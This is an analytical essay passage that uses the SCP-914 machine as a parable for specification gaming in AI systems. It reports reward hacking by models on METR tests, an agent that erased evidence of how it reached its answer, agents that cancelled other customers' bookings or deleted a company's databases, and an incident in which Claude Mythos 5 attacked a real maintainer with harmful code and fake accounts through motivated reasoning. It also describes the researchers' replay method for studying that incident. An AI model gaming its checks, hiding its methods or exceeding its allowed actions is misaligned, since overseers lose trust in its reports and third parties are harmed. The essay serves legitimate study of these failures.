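A defender can reply that a parable only has to illustrate a possibility, as the story of Midas does without evidence of how often people regret their wishes. This is a good reply as far as it goes. One stress ball would be enough to show that a familiar phrase can have a meaning its user never thought of, even if every other test in the log were dull. The ambiguity is in the English, so it doesn't matter whether the machine is a toy or a wreck.

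The reply doesn't support the stronger lesson that turning the dial further tends to make things worse. The outputs on Very Fine are often the strangest, but this is at least partly because the writing guidelines favor a surprise on the last setting. A story also can't show that a real system would behave this way, since the writer chooses both the instruction and the result. Evidence for that has to come from systems that people have built and run.

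## How the machine compares with specification gaming in AI systems

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between SCP-914 and AI. The nearest thing is *Thought Experiments About Cognition*, a post on the elmerdata.ai blog that draws comparisons with two other objects from the wiki, though neither comparison is about instructions. Anyone who tries to describe SCP-426, a toaster, starts talking as if they were the toaster. The blogger likens this to language models, which can reason quite differently when somebody rephrases a question. People forget SCP-055 as soon as they leave the room, which reminds the blogger of knowledge that a company has on file but can't find.

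To be a good parable of specification gaming, SCP-914 should share four features with the real cases: the user's instruction leaves out most of what they want, the system satisfies the instruction literally, it does so by searching for a high score, and it fails because it misreads the user. The machine has some of these features, and the last one no longer describes AI systems well.

### A wish with most of it missing

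SCP-914's operator specifies almost nothing about the result they want. The dial has five positions, so choosing one conveys less information than typing a single letter, which picks out one of 26. The choice of object adds some information, but the operator can't say what the object is for.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a more flexible device in his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. His imaginary "Outcome Pump" is a time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. It has no mind and doesn't understand English. When a fire traps the user's elderly mother in a building, the user sets the pump to get her far away from the building's center. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air.

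This could happen without any malice. Suppose that, without the pump, a firefighter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying her out alive, and an explosion has a 1 in 100 chance of throwing her out dead. Both outcomes satisfy the wish, and the pump resets any other outcome. The explosion is ten times as likely as the rescue, so it happens in 10 cases out of 11.

The user could add that she must be alive, but that doesn't rule out terrible injuries, and a condition about injuries would leave some other gap. Yudkowsky's pump also has an "Emergency Regret Button", meant to exclude outcomes the user would hate. If the user presses it, the pump almost always resets that future. In the story, a burning beam kills the user before they can press the button, so this future scores very well. Yudkowsky concludes that with such a device "No wish is safe", and that a safe genie would have to share all of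 its user's standards.

SCP-914 fits this part of the comparison only crudely. Its operator can't add conditions, so the log provides no evidence of whether a longer instruction would have helped.

People who use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, can write instructions as long as they like and still leave out something obvious. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes an agent whose user wanted a place in a full gym class. The agent cancelled other customers' bookings and took one of the freed places, which the user had presumably never thought to forbid. In another case from the paper, an agent ran into a problem during a routine task at a company and, while trying to solve it, deleted the company's database and all the backups.

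### What "Fine" asks for

Anyone could check that the gym customer got a place in the class. Specification gaming requires a specification clear enough for people to agree that the system met it, even if they hate how it did so.

The 1:1 setting sometimes passes this test. In test 1200 of the log on the SCP Wiki, the intern refined copper wire on 1:1 and got another spool of copper wire, made by a company that the Foundation secretly runs. Most people would accept that as an equivalent. "Fine" is much worse, because it doesn't name a property. A finer pocket watch could be thinner, more accurate or more ornate, and a clockwork bird isn't clearly any of these. Nobody can say whether the bird satisfied the instruction, so it is hard to call it specification gaming.

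The parable can be partly defended by arguing that the object supplies the missing word. The dial setting means "more", and the label "Bouncy Ball" shows more of what. This works fairly well for the ball, the stress ball and the song "Toxic", but not for the watches.

People give AI systems vague instructions too, such as "make this email better". If the new email is worse, they would naturally complain that the program has poor taste or guessed wrong. They wouldn't say it had exploited a loophole, because the request was too vague to have one.

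### The upside-down block

In the best-known cases of specification gaming, the specification was a number. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, collected many of them in *Specification gaming* (2020). One involved a simulated robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They gave it points for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm wasn't touching the block. If the blocks are the same size, the scores come out like this:

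| Position of the red block | Height of its bottom face | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| Right way up on the table | Zero | No |
| Right way up on the blue block | One block | Yes |
| Upside down on the table | One block | No |

The arm learned to flip the red block over. Its program used reinforcement learning: it tried many movements, received a score and gradually shifted toward those that scored well. To stack the block, the arm has to grip it, lift it, line it up and let go. Flipping it earns about the same score and is much easier, so a program that explores by trial and error is likely to discover flipping first.

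Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026) describes some stranger examples from DeepMind's list of such cases. Simulated creatures bred for speed grew very tall and then fell over. This worked because the top of a tall object moves fast as it falls. If a rigid pole 10 meters tall topples, its tip hits the ground at about 60 km/h, faster than any human sprinter, and the tip of a taller pole lands even faster. In another case, a program that had evolved to play a board game made invalid moves so far away on the board that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed.

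Nobody gives SCP-914 a score, and it doesn't learn from its failures. Dr. Gears couldn't tell it that he disliked the bird, and the later objects were no closer to anything he might have wanted. The ball that left the Earth looks more like the result of a search, but it was Dr. Brown who repeated the process, by putting each ball back into the booth.

Learning isn't essential, since the Outcome Pump doesn't learn either. But the pump does discard every future that fails to meet a standard. SCP-914 might conceivably do something similar during the five to ten minutes of a run, when nobody can see inside, though nothing in the log indicates what it would be comparing. The only search we can be sure of was done by the writers, who could see which entries the moderators accepted and write more like those.

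The parable's biggest gap is that it doesn't show how optimization favors mistakes that score well. The arm learned to flip the block because flipping it scored well, not through random error, and a better search would have found the flip sooner. A reader who knew only SCP-914 might conclude that literal-minded machines are erratic, but real ones can exploit the same mistake very consistently.

### Knowing what someone meant

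The stress ball that attacks people seems to come from a misunderstanding. A current language model wouldn't make that mistake, because it has learned from many descriptions of people squeezing stress balls to relax.

Some people argued in 2026 that language models make the old stories about genies and King Midas out of date. Programmers once had to turn a word like "happiness" into a formula before a computer could pursue it, and nobody knew how. Language models learn what such words mean from the way people use them. They can usually tell which of several meanings a person has in mind, and they often ask when they can't. If a child asks where to find the farm that the family dog went to, a literal-minded program would list farms, but a good language model would recognize that the dog has probably died and suggest that the child ask their parents.

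A 2022 experiment supports this view. OpenAI used examples and ratings from people to train a small model, InstructGPT, to follow instructions. Human judges preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Developers could evidently teach a model to do what people meant, and making it bigger wasn't enough.

Rob Bensinger had answered an earlier form of the argument in a 2013 essay called *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. He agreed that a very intelligent machine would understand what people wanted, but argued that understanding a wish doesn't give the machine a reason to fulfill it, just as a con artist can understand his victims without wanting to help them. In Bensinger's view, programmers would have to make the machine care about human wishes before it became too powerful to correct.

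Language models weaken part of his case. He worried that programmers would have to specify a goal before the machine was clever enough to help them. A language model learns what words mean first, and its developers can then describe in plain English how it should behave, which makes the job much easier than it looked in 2013. His main distinction still holds. A system misreads an intention when it is wrong about what the person wanted, and disregards the intention when it understands what the person wanted but does something else.

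METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that some models, especially OpenAI's o3, often exploited the test environment instead of doing the intended work, which researchers call "reward hacking". *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes the task on which models cheated most. The model had to speed up a program that trained another model, while keeping the trained result the same. A program that skipped the training and copied a finished model would look extremely fast.

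A separate study, *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, compared o3 with four other models. One of its four scenarios was adapted from METR's test. Another came from Palisade Research, which had told models to beat a strong chess program and found that some of them tampered with the file that stored the position. The chess moves Professor "Q" got from SCP-914, by contrast, were legal. Of the five models, o3 cheated the most, often even when told not to. The study used another language model with a single set of instructions to decide what counted as cheating, so the exact rates may not be reliable, but the gap between o3 and the rest was large.

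Models released after o3 have the same problem. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) covers eight kinds of task, some without programming, and reports that every leading model tested exploited its specification. Grok 4 was among the worst. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, an article on a more recent METR study, describes an Anthropic agent that used a loophole although its instructions forbade cheating and workarounds. In another test, an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then inserted code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its answer. METR's researchers didn't think this was cause for alarm yet.

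These cases fit poorly with the picture of a literal-minded genie. Midas got exactly what he asked for, but an agent that cheats after being told not to violates both the literal instruction and the intention behind it, while still satisfying the scoring system. An AI system often has two specifications, the words its user typed and the measure used to judge its success, and it can understand the first perfectly while working toward the second.

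A model might still have reasoned that its shortcut wasn't cheating. That is less plausible for the model that erased the evidence, because it had little reason to hide something nobody would object to.

### Asking the model separately

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had an unusually good chance to distinguish the two kinds of failure. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, and the model attacked a real, unrelated software project. It submitted harmful code and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). During the exercise the model had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the test.

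If it sincerely believed that, the attack was a misreading. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident without an internet connection. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary just before the attack, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet connection was real. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

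With about four additions, Mythos 5 became more likely than not to answer that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed.

They also added a section that told the model in capital letters not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%, but clearly far below 100%. The explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks, although sixteen pieces of evidence about harm to a real person had no effect. This is a little like Midas's problem after all, since a written rule affected the model's behavior much more than an intention it could infer.

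Mythos 5 was one of six models, out of the seven compared, that frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack, but it may have behaved well partly because it suspected it was being tested.

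A more awkward objection is that the replays really were simulations, so a model that continued because it thought nobody could get hurt would have been right. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison, since it recognized the simulation too often. They also looked at the reasons Mythos 5 gave, and many were bad. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Plenty of human programmers use such assistants, so the file is no evidence either way.

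The researchers listed 15 clearly invalid arguments of this sort. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which let the model finish its task, and the researchers found none for the opposite conclusion. Honest mistakes would probably point in both directions at least some of the time, so the researchers suspect "motivated reasoning".

So the line between misreading and disregarding isn't as sharp as Bensinger's title suggests. A system can misread a situation because the misreading is convenient. Anthropic investigated several incidents involving its own models and found both what it calls "biased reasoning", in which Claude ignored or misinterpreted evidence that it was on the real internet, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

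Models can also fail to consider harm to real people or systems. In the replays that ended in an attack, they explicitly considered it 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. In the other replays, the model might have given the right answer if somebody had asked about harm, but nobody asks an agent that in the middle of a task.

SCP-914 could belong to either group. The stress ball looks like a misreading. The family ring is closer to Bensinger's genie, since the machine somehow had the name of the prisoner's dead relative and still turned her heirloom into something else. The institute could learn more about Mythos 5 by comparing its answers with its actions. That comparison is harder with SCP-914, which answered Dr. Veritas's question with a quotation from Descartes.
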